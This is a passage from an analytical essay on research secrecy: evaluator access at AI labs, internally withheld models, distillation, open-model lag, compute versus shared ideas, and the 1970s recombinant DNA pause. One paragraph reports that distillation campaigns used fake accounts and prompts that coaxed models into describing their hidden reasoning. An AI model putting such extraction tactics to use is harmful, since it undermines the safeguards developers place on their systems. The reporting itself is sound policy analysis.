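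*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar terms for Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said this was far less than employee-like access, partly because no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

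Transluce is allowed to test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. This restriction is hard to explain by trade secrets alone, because an evaluator could report that a model deceives people without revealing how OpenAI trained it. The restriction makes more sense if OpenAI also wants to hide how capable its unreleased models are, which would fit Ding's theory of why some labs stay silent.

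### Models that stay inside the company

A company can also withhold a whole model. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), Field interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 and asked whether labs would release models that could do AI research. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about models that can speed up AI research, half expected labs to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

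The researchers most often attributed secrecy to the wish to keep an advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, because a chip serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One interviewee guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. Only six mentioned security, and part of that concern was that rivals would copy a released model through distillation.

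Money also pushes companies to release models. One start-up founder argued that people overestimate how long labs will keep models secret, because labs must show growing revenue to raise billions of dollars a year. A company can partly avoid choosing between revenue and secrecy by keeping its larger model private, using it to improve a smaller one, and funding its research with sales of the smaller model.

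The interviews are better evidence about the reasons than about the numbers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and the 25 who took part may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them were found through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so before, so at least some knew the pressures firsthand.

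Safety can be a real reason for withholding a model. Anthropic said Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding software flaws for a general release. It gave access to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic also publicised the model's abilities, which it would have been less likely to do if it only wanted to protect its lead. Limiting access saved computing power, so the decision probably cost Anthropic less than its lost sales suggest.

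Released models are a poor guide to how far AI has advanced, because labs may have better ones they haven't released. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, testing and improvements before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. During those months it released ChatGPT with a weaker model, so people who were impressed by ChatGPT in late 2022 were using a model that OpenAI had already surpassed.

A fixed delay in releasing models makes public progress later but not slower. If $F(t)$ is the capability of the best internal model at time $t$, and companies release models after $L$ months, the public sees $F(t-L)$. If $L$ changes, progress looks faster or slower to the public than it is.

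Suppose the delay grows from three months to nine over two years. The public then sees only 18 months of frontier progress in those 24 months, so AI seems to advance at three quarters of its true pace. If companies cut the delay back to three months over the next half-year, the public sees a year of progress in six months, and AI seems to speed up suddenly even though its true pace hasn't changed.

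The error could be larger if the internal models speed up research. NPR reports that in November 2026, an outside assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to develop new models raised concern about how close companies were to recursive self-improvement. Outsiders would see such a speed-up in released models only after a delay, and a company could hide part of it for longer by selling weaker versions.

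The usual measures of who is ahead leave out unreleased models. The four-month gap that Epoch AI reports between open-weight and closed models is based only on models the public can use. If a leading lab's best internal model is three months ahead of its best product, open-weight developers are about seven months behind the frontier.

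## How fast secret AI advances spread, and what secrecy costs in speed

A company's secret methods reach its rivals when employees change jobs, when rivals study its products or have the same idea, and sometimes when someone steals them. In 2026 the best open-weight models have usually trailed closed ones by four to seven months, so few advances stay exclusive for long. Secrecy could still slow progress substantially even when the lag is short, because leaders and followers might both have moved faster if they had shared their methods.

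### Researchers who change jobs

A researcher who joins a rival can explain which ideas worked and, just as usefully, which ones failed. Employers can forbid people to take files but can't easily stop them from using what they remember. California, where several leading labs are headquartered, generally does not enforce agreements that stop people from working for competitors.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 60% went to three direct competitors: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the work on Gemini, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's protein-folding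 system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic.

In spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 people in these roles for each one who left. By summer 2026 it was hiring about two. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with tighter publication rules, such as the embargo on strategic papers. If researchers leave because they can't publish, secrecy drives away people who know the unpublished methods. However, rivals were also offering more money, and 39% of the leavers went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which also keep many methods secret. Many of those who moved there probably had reasons other than the publication rules.

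Staff moves spread ideas mainly among the leading American labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Researchers also move from poorer labs to richer ones, which brings ideas to the leaders too. Zeki counted people, but no one has measured how much of a lab's lead a departing researcher takes with them.

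### What rivals can learn from a model's answers

A company that sells access to a model also lets rivals distil it, by asking it many questions, discarding the poor answers and training their own models on the rest. Some skills transfer better this way than others. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on answers from R1, its reasoning model. One with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, according to figures that Epoch AI collected. But on a test of graduate-level science it scored 62% to R1's 72%, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%.

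In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Nathan Lambert, who helped train the open Olmo models, estimated in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150–400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A comparable dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so he thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model, though he considered DeepSeek's share too small to matter.

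Lambert sees distillation as a substitute for chips. A developer that can't buy enough chips can pay an American company to run the teacher model on the American company's hardware. Chinese developers can do this more easily than they can smuggle in tens of thousands of chips.

But distillation may be losing importance. Lambert, posting as natolambert, explained in *How distillation is used today* (August 2026) that copied answers mainly give a model a starting point. Reinforcement learning then contributes a growing share of the improvement, and it requires the model to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (beren, 2026) also attributed the largest gains to reinforcement learning. beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, so he knows the method first-hand but has some reason to play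 it down.

Companies can make distillation harder by showing users less, but this also hinders research. Google used to let users see the reasoning steps of its Gemini models, and outside researchers built on them. Google then hid the steps, and Lambert thinks it probably did so because it feared distillation.

### The American accusations of September 2026

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies wrote that these campaigns formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

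The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of running campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late 2024. They alleged that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from the newer Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 models by mid-2026. Operators allegedly hid behind fake accounts and resellers, and used prompts that got models to describe their hidden reasoning. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's stated training cost of $5.6 million, which they said left out the cost of distilled data. They thought the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, but did not accuse it of directing them. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the accusations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

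Distillation is legal and common in many countries, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). Some of the Chinese researchers described their methods openly. A team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model.

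The same article reports the main disagreement about how much of China's progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because American chip restrictions look more successful and Chinese engineers look less successful if Chinese progress depends on American models.

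The number of exchanges shows how much these companies took, but not how much that improved their models. The release dates are some evidence against the strongest version of the American claim. Lambert notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 appeared too soon to have gained much from distilling Claude Fable 5, then the leading American model, although they could have gained from earlier models. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, which would shrink a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. If that is right, distillation explains much of how Chinese developers stay within a few months of the leaders, but they would still need good methods of their own.

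Relying on distillation is also risky for the companies that do it. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American companies get better at blocking the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Shanghai researchers warned in 2024 that relying too much on distillation could also stifle original work.

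Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American companies were also building products on Chinese open models.

### Reverse-engineering, rediscovery and theft

Once rivals know that something is possible, they know where to spend their effort. In late 2020 DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 but gave only a general description of its design. Epoch AI notes that within about seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, which scored 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. DeepMind published its full method on the same day the academics published theirs, so no one knows how long the academics would have needed to close the gap on their own.

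OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI did not publish its training recipe, but several labs followed within months. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest it used about a tenth of o1's compute. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic method in about two weeks.

Rivals copied o1 quickly, which suggests that they were already close to the idea. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that every major lab was publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024. The speed of the copying therefore depended partly on earlier openness, and an idea developed entirely in secret might take longer to reproduce.

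Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the first strong closed model of each period. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first version of o1, and then 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading models of late 2025 on tasks such as programming and web research. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each generation, but they have data on only three generations. They also acknowledge that benchmarks make open models look better than they are. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their own combined score, but they still preferred Fable for daily work.

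Rivals can steal things they cannot infer from a product, such as the exact training code or the weights. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Espionage saved the Soviet Union perhaps two or three years on the atomic bomb. Stolen AI methods save less time when rivals can match a released model within half a year by other means. Stolen weights could save much more, especially for a developer with few chips, because they contain the result of all the computing used in training. Successful thefts are likely to stay secret, so court cases are a poor guide to how often they happen.

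### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the results and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was six months if the open model had to have the higher score outright.

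An earlier Epoch AI study, from October 2025, found an average lag of three months. That study covered nearly three years and the new one only five months, so the difference may not be a lasting change. Later measurements on particular skills are mostly longer:

| What the test covers | When | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
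| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | model released in June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The autumn figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had earlier measured a lag of 6–10 months in hacking, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. CAISI, an American government testing centre, examined the same model, GLM-5.2, and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that in July Kimi K3 ranked third on a widely used index of general capability. Kimi K3's release may have shortened the general lag for a while.

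Epoch AI warns that its four-month figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public tests. The index also leaves out unreleased models, which rivals cannot yet study. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

The choice of test can also make a gap appear to close. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* proves that cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones on any test with a maximum score, because both approach the maximum. Expensive models may keep or extend their lead on a measure with no upper limit, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete.

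Knowing the exact lag would not be enough to estimate how much secrecy slows progress. In the earlier example, four equal labs that never share their ideas advance at the same pace, so none trails the others, but all four are much slower than if they shared. Estimating the slowdown requires knowing how much of a lab's progress comes from ideas that other labs could have used.

### Compute and ideas in 809 models

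Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of ideas from the effect of compute. They used each model's training compute, release period and developer to predict its score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and treated whatever remained as particular to the model. As a formula:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

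Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ and $c_i$ is its training compute. $\delta_t$ measures the effect of methods that improve everyone's models over time, $\nu_j$ is the advantage of developer $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remainder. The left side stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where gains are harder to make.

Ten times as much compute raised the left side by 0.789. Models from the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, gained 0.692 over those from the first, October 2022 to September 2023, at the same compute. Shared progress was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

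$$10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

The same conversion can be used to value a developer's own methods. Microsoft's models performed as if they had about 61 times as much compute as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's performed as if they had only 2.3 times as much. These differences are evidence of secret methods, but they explain less of the performance of the best models. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the first period and 88% in the last, and compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two. Efficiency also varied within the same company, where an efficient model could get 41 times as much out of its compute as an inefficient one.

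The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they could not count the compute these models use while answering. The study therefore misses most of the effect of reasoning, the period's most important new idea. When they included these models, compute still mattered most for frontier progress, but by less. On a mathematics benchmark, shared progress accounted for a factor of 11 instead of 7.5.

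A developer's apparent efficiency may also come from distillation. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a teacher model as part of a developer's "secret sauce". The 50-fold fall they report in the compute needed for a modest score ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's output. The compute they assign to Minitron roughly matches that last step alone, so some of the measured efficiency gain comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model.

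### What sharing was worth

A rough calculation turns these results into an estimate of what sharing contributed. Compute grew about 5,000 times and shared methods gave a factor of 7.5, so together they multiplied effective compute by 37,500. Gains that multiply are easiest to compare by their logarithms:

$$\frac{\log_{10} 7.5}{\log_{10} 7.5 + \log_{10} 5000} = \frac{0.88}{0.88 + 3.70} \approx 0.19$$

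Sharing supplied roughly a fifth of the combined growth. The two top models in the comparison, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, came out 19 months apart. Without any of the shared progress, but with compute added at the same rate, the same combined growth would have taken 23 to 24 months.

Full secrecy might have delayed progress by less than those four or five extra months. "Shared" progress in the study means any improvement that appears across the field, whether through papers, departing employees or independent discovery. Even under full secrecy, labs would have found some of these improvements themselves, and others would have leaked.

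But secrecy might also have slowed progress much more than the calculation suggests. Companies bought 5,000 times as much compute partly because published methods had shown that larger models work better. Without those methods, they might have bought less compute and achieved less with it. Epoch AI notes that some inventions, including the transformer, save more compute the larger the model is, whereas the calculation assumes that a method helps equally at every size. It also assumes that everything researchers published before October 2022 would still have been public.

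The figure of 5,000 is shaky because OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and Mertens and colleagues relied on an outside estimate. Epoch AI's equally rough estimate for Grok 4, a very large model released later, is only an eighth as high. If GPT-4.5 used only that much compute, growth was about 600-fold and sharing supplied nearly a quarter of the total.

The problem is larger for DeepSeek-V3, the top model when Mertens and colleagues leave out the closed models with estimated compute. Their compute figure for it is about 19 times Epoch AI's, apparently because they count all 671 billion parameters, although only 37 billion are active for each token. On Epoch AI's figures, compute grew only fourfold between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, while the score rose from 30% to 73%. At the study's rate, a fourfold increase accounts for about a quarter of that gain. Better methods and data,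 public or private, would have to account for most of the rest. The error also makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it was.

### Whether open work feeds the next breakthrough

This evidence could mean that secrecy hardly affects the pace of AI, because compute drives the frontier, rivals copy most advances within months, and a lab that hides its methods can still read what others publish. Epoch AI's analysis of the compute gap mostly supports this view. Even if a company learned a rival's new method immediately, it would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. Publication would therefore not let a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute overtake it.

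That argument is about who leads, but secrecy could slow the whole field without changing the order. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 published innovations used in the initial training of two strong open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Of the 17 found for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek invented only five and got the other 12 from outside. Its true share may be even smaller, because developers tend to cite their own work.

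About half of the 36 innovations took no more compute to develop than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The researchers who designed the transformer used a single machine with eight chips. FlashAttention, which speeds up a central step in transformers, came from university researchers. So groups without large budgets can produce methods that matter for the most advanced models, provided they know what others have tried. Barnett could not examine closed models, which may rely less on outside work.

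Secrecy also wastes compute because companies repeat each other's experiments. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If the leading AI companies published what they had learned, these companies could skip some of the experiments and use the chips to test something new.

Chinese labs provide a partial test of how much secrecy slows progress, because many of them still publish their methods. The US congressional commission on China (USCC) concluded in *Two Loops* (2026) that this openness was speeding up improvement among Chinese labs. The leading American labs can use the same publications, including DeepSeek's methods for reducing memory use and for reinforcement learning. As long as some strong labs publish, secrecy elsewhere slows the frontier only a little. It would slow the frontier more if the remaining open labs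 stopped publishing too, and Alibaba already keeps its best models closed.

The first reading is therefore more convincing for progress over a year or so, when labs mostly apply known methods with more compute. Over a longer period, the field needs new methods. Labs copied o1 quickly, but this is weak evidence that secrecy would do no harm over that longer period, because they had learned much of what they needed from published research. No study has measured how many new methods would never appear, or would appear years later, if everyone stopped publishing.

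### Whether self-improving labs still need outsiders

Recursive self-improvement could replace some of the outside ideas that secrecy cuts off. AI systems that do research could give a lab the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers, none of whom would publish or resign. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected them to grow within a few years. A lab with more chips can run more AI researchers, so it could pull ahead even if its rivals' share of the world's compute stayed the same.

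In the four-lab example, the labs are equal and never find the same idea, so a lab that loses access to the others keeps only a quarter of the field's ideas. If AI makes all four labs ten times as productive, each lab advances much faster alone but still misses three quarters of what the field discovers. Secrecy therefore slows each lab as much as before, relative to what sharing would achieve.

The result changes if self-improvement makes only one lab ten times as productive. That lab would then produce ten of every 13 ideas, so it would lose only 23% of the total by working alone. If it stopped publishing, the other three labs would lose 77%, compared with 25% when all four were equal.

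Two features of AI research could weaken this effect. If AI researchers propose ideas faster than a lab's chips can test them, other labs' published results would save the leader scarce compute. Similar AI systems may also have similar ideas, so followers could rediscover more of what the leader hides. But outside researchers with small budgets may contribute less. Barnett found that the compute used to develop new methods, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than chips became cheaper.

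Self-improvement would also block some of the ways secrets now leak. Rivals cannot distil a model that its owner never releases. Employees who leave can describe the methods but cannot legally take the AI system that found them. They may also understand less of the research once AI systems do most of it. An early sign of this change would be open models falling further behind while the gap in compute stayed the same. The longer lags of autumn 2026 are not yet that sign, because they come from tests of particular skills rather than the general index.

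## Genetic engineering: the research halt of 1974 and the rules that followed

In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their experiments for safety reasons but went on publishing, unlike the physicists and cryptographers described earlier, who continued their research but kept results secret. The halt lasted about seven months, and strict rules followed it. The people involved disagreed about whether this caution held back their field or protected it.

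### Joining genes from different species

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, explains the usual method. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA called plasmids. Scientists cut plasmids open with an enzyme, use the same kind of enzyme to cut up DNA from another species, such as a frog, and mix the two. Some of the loops close with a piece of frog DNA inside. Scientists then put these loops back into bacteria, which copy the new piece every time they divide.

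In 1971 Paul Berg's group at Stanford University led this work. It was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. The group considered growing the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, phoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed growing it in *E. coli*. In June 1972 Berg's student Janet Mertz made such hybrid molecules by a new and much easier method, but destroyed them instead of putting them into bacteria.

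Berg lost his lead because of his caution. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall from him, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) joined genes from two bacterial plasmids and got *E. coli* to copy them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history written for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 events, concludes that Berg's decision gave them the opportunity. The field lost at most the nine months between Mertz's molecules and Cohen and Boyer's experiment. It may have lost no time, since nobody knows whether her molecules would have worked.

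### The halt and the Asilomar conference

Cohen wanted to keep the result quiet until he and Boyer had published it, but Boyer described it at a conference in June 1973. Worried listeners asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy put Berg in charge.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in a cell. They feared that altered *E. coli* might escape and pass dangerous genes to other bacteria. They admitted that they had no evidence of actual harm and that the halt would delay worthwhile research. They asked scientists to think carefully before putting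 ordinary animal genes into bacteria, but not to stop doing so.

Many scientists objected, but Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed the halt. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes a bad-tempered meeting. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the halt to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, promoted using microbes too weak to survive outside a laboratory. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be liable for accidents and that government agencies might take over the rules. This made the scientists more determined to reach their own agreement.

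On the last morning, they voted to resume most experiments with safeguards. Four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against the final statement. The next day, a new committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

### Graded rules and a city that wanted its own

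NIH (1976) released full guidelines on June 23, 1976. They banned a few experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment:

| Level | What the laboratory needed |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary practice in a hospital microbiology laboratory |
| P2 | Safety cabinets for some steps |
| P3 | Air that flows inward through the whole laboratory |
| P4 | Airtight cabinets that scientists reach into through built-in gloves |

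The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment. The lowest used K-12, a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. The higher levels required weakened strains, and before using one, scientists had to give NIH data on how poorly it survived.

That summer a dispute broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over Harvard University's plan for a P3 laboratory, which some of its own biologists opposed. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council halted the work while a board of residents, including a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, heard more than 75 hours of evidence. Talbot says the council called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research, while *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes a three-month halt to all recombinant DNA work. The council did not adopt final rules until February 1977. The rules allowed most research to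 go ahead but banned P4 work and added to the federal requirements. David Baltimore of MIT, another signer of the 1974 letter, wrote to his university that "We need to be cloning now" and complained that the city forbade research that NIH allowed.

In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the E. coli strain K-12 was harmless and that adding foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH substantially relaxed its rules in December 1978, lowering the containment level for many experiments and exempting others. After that, it revised the rules about every three months.

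### How much time biologists lost

The halt ran from July 1974 to February 1975 and covered only two types of experiment. The rules that followed probably delayed research more than the halt did. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, calls it a two-year moratorium on recombinant DNA research, apparently counting up to the 1976 guidelines. That is too long for most of the field, which was working under interim rules by March 1975. But scientists whose experiments needed a scarce P3 or P4 laboratory faced heavy restrictions until the end of 1978, almost four and a half years after the letter.

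Some of that time was not wasted because, as Stern points out, related techniques improved greatly between 1974 and 1976. Walter Gilbert and Allan Maxam at Harvard found a way to read DNA about ten times faster, and a team at MIT built an artificial gene from its chemical parts. Biologists needed both techniques to exploit recombinant DNA. But there is little sign that the halt caused these advances. The artificial gene took nine years, so the team must have started long before 1974.

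### The race to make human insulin

The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows more precisely how the rules affected research. People with diabetes then relied on insulin from animals. The main competitors were Gilbert's group at Harvard, a group at UCSF, and Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976.

In January 1977 Axel Ullrich at UCSF began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that he believed NIH had cleared. NIH had approved it but not yet certified it for use. The team discovered the mistake on February 4, carried on until early March, and eventually destroyed the bacteria it had made. It announced success with a certified plasmid in May, so obeying the rule delayed the team by about two months. Some people later suspected that the delay was shorter, because the team finished the published experiment only three weeks after NIH certified the second plasmid. An observer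 in Boyer's laboratory wrote that among young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

Copying the human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and there were very few. Boyer avoided the problem by having chemists build the gene from scratch. The guidelines were strict about natural human DNA because it might contain unknown and dangerous sequences, but the chemists knew every letter of an artificial gene. Arthur Riggs, one of Boyer's partners, later said that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Insulin suited this approach because it is small. Its two chains have 21 and 30 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Each amino acid takes three letters of DNA, so the two artificial genes needed only 63 and 90 letters, plus a few to mark where each began and ended.

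Genentech tested the method on an even smaller hormone in 1977 and announced human insulin on September 6, 1978 (*How to produce 'marketable and profitable results for the company'*). Gilbert, fearing delays in Cambridge, had arranged to do his experiments at Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory. He told The Harvard Crimson (*A Scientific Race*, 1978) that Genentech's method was inefficient and would work only for small genes, while his own group wanted a way to make proteins of any size. Gilbert was a competitor, but his point about size was reasonable because making DNA was so laborious at the time.

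Eighteen months passed between UCSF's first rat clones and Genentech's human insulin. Even without the P4 requirement, UCSF would have needed some of that time to obtain the human gene and get bacteria to make a usable protein from it. As a rough guess, the rules delayed human insulin by at most a year, and possibly not at all. Eli Lilly, Genentech's partner, began selling it only in 1982, after years of work on manufacturing and testing. Berg and Singer also blame technical difficulties for the slow arrival of other products.

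The rules did affect who won, because they slowed the two universities and helped Genentech, a start-up that had only twelve employees when it joined the race, according to the company's *Cloning Insulin*. Another reason for Genentech's success, according to Stern, was that it could concentrate on one product, while the university laboratories also had to train students and answer scientific questions.

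### Whether caution prevented harsher rules

Berg and Singer argue that biologists benefited in the long run from their early caution. The United States avoided a restrictive national law, and officials accepted guidelines they could loosen as evidence came in. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, adds that the public trusted the scientists because those with the most to gain from the research had raised the alarm. Congress considered 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, consider Asilomar a remarkable success even though the fears discussed there now seem greatly exaggerated.

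However, all 16 bills came after the scientists' warning, which had helped create the fear Congress was responding to. In 1981, when a company wanted to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge, an alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel if the technique had frightened experts a few years earlier. In a March 1977 television interview quoted by Distillations, Berg said that speaking out had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again.

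The public might have become alarmed even if scientists had said nothing. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces public argument about a "biological revolution" in West Germany and the United States back to the 1960s. Some biologists were already alarmed by 1971, and one of them could have gone to the press. Congress might then have faced a scandal with no working rules in place. The guidelines therefore plausibly prevented a law once the dispute had begun. There is much less support for the stronger claim that raising the alarm sped up biology.

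Critics of the rules can point out that scientists have since done many millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, so years of restrictions prevented no known accident. Cambridge's health commissioner acknowledged in 1977 that many local biologists felt "severely handicapped" compared with colleagues elsewhere. Fredrickson, who had issued the guidelines as NIH director, argued against using the later safety record to judge the decisions made at Asilomar. His argument is fair to the people who made those decisions, but biologists still lost time because of the restrictions.

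Clear rules helped some companies. Scheffler shows that Biogen, which Gilbert co-founded, chose Cambridge for its American laboratory in 1980 partly because the city had already debated and set its rules, while neighbouring cities might still impose rules of any kind. The Genetics Institute, another biotechnology company, gave up on a site in Somerville, met protests in Boston, and moved to Cambridge in 1982. Banks later asked for proof of the city's approval before they lent money for laboratories. But both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and Biogen had helped to rewrite the city's rules. California's industry grew quickly at first under looser local rules, so strict rules were not necessary for growth.

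Comparisons between countries are of limited use, because no leading country continued the research without rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, describe how a European organisation of molecular biologists helped to shape guidelines on both continents. Britain gave its regulators legal powers that their American counterparts lacked, so early caution did not prevent legislation everywhere. Yet Gilbert went to Britain for work he could not do at home, which suggests that he cared more about having a suitable laboratory than about whether the rules were legally binding. The public did not trust every use of the technique, and Berg notes that some countries later banned genetically modified crops while accepting medicines made with the same methods.

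### Why biologists complied

Few people could do these experiments in 1974, and many of them knew each other. The halt was also narrow, and the letter announcing it called for a conference early the next year, so nobody was giving up a line of research indefinitely. Most of the scientists depended on public money, so NIH could enforce its 1976 guidelines through funding. Hardly any had a product to sell, unlike the companies that the 2023 open letter on AI asked to pause. But commercial interest was growing. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the halt, although both men had signed the letter.

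NIH had no such power over private companies. Many followed the guidelines voluntarily, which became easier as NIH relaxed them. If the evidence had taken ten years to arrive instead of three, or had been less reassuring, scientists and companies might have lost patience. Berg doubted in 2004 that the Asilomar model would work as well for newer disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, because they involved commercial interests and moral disagreements. The biologists at Asilomar had mainly disagreed about whether their experiments were dangerous, a question further research could answer.

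## Dangerous pathogens: research pauses and security rules

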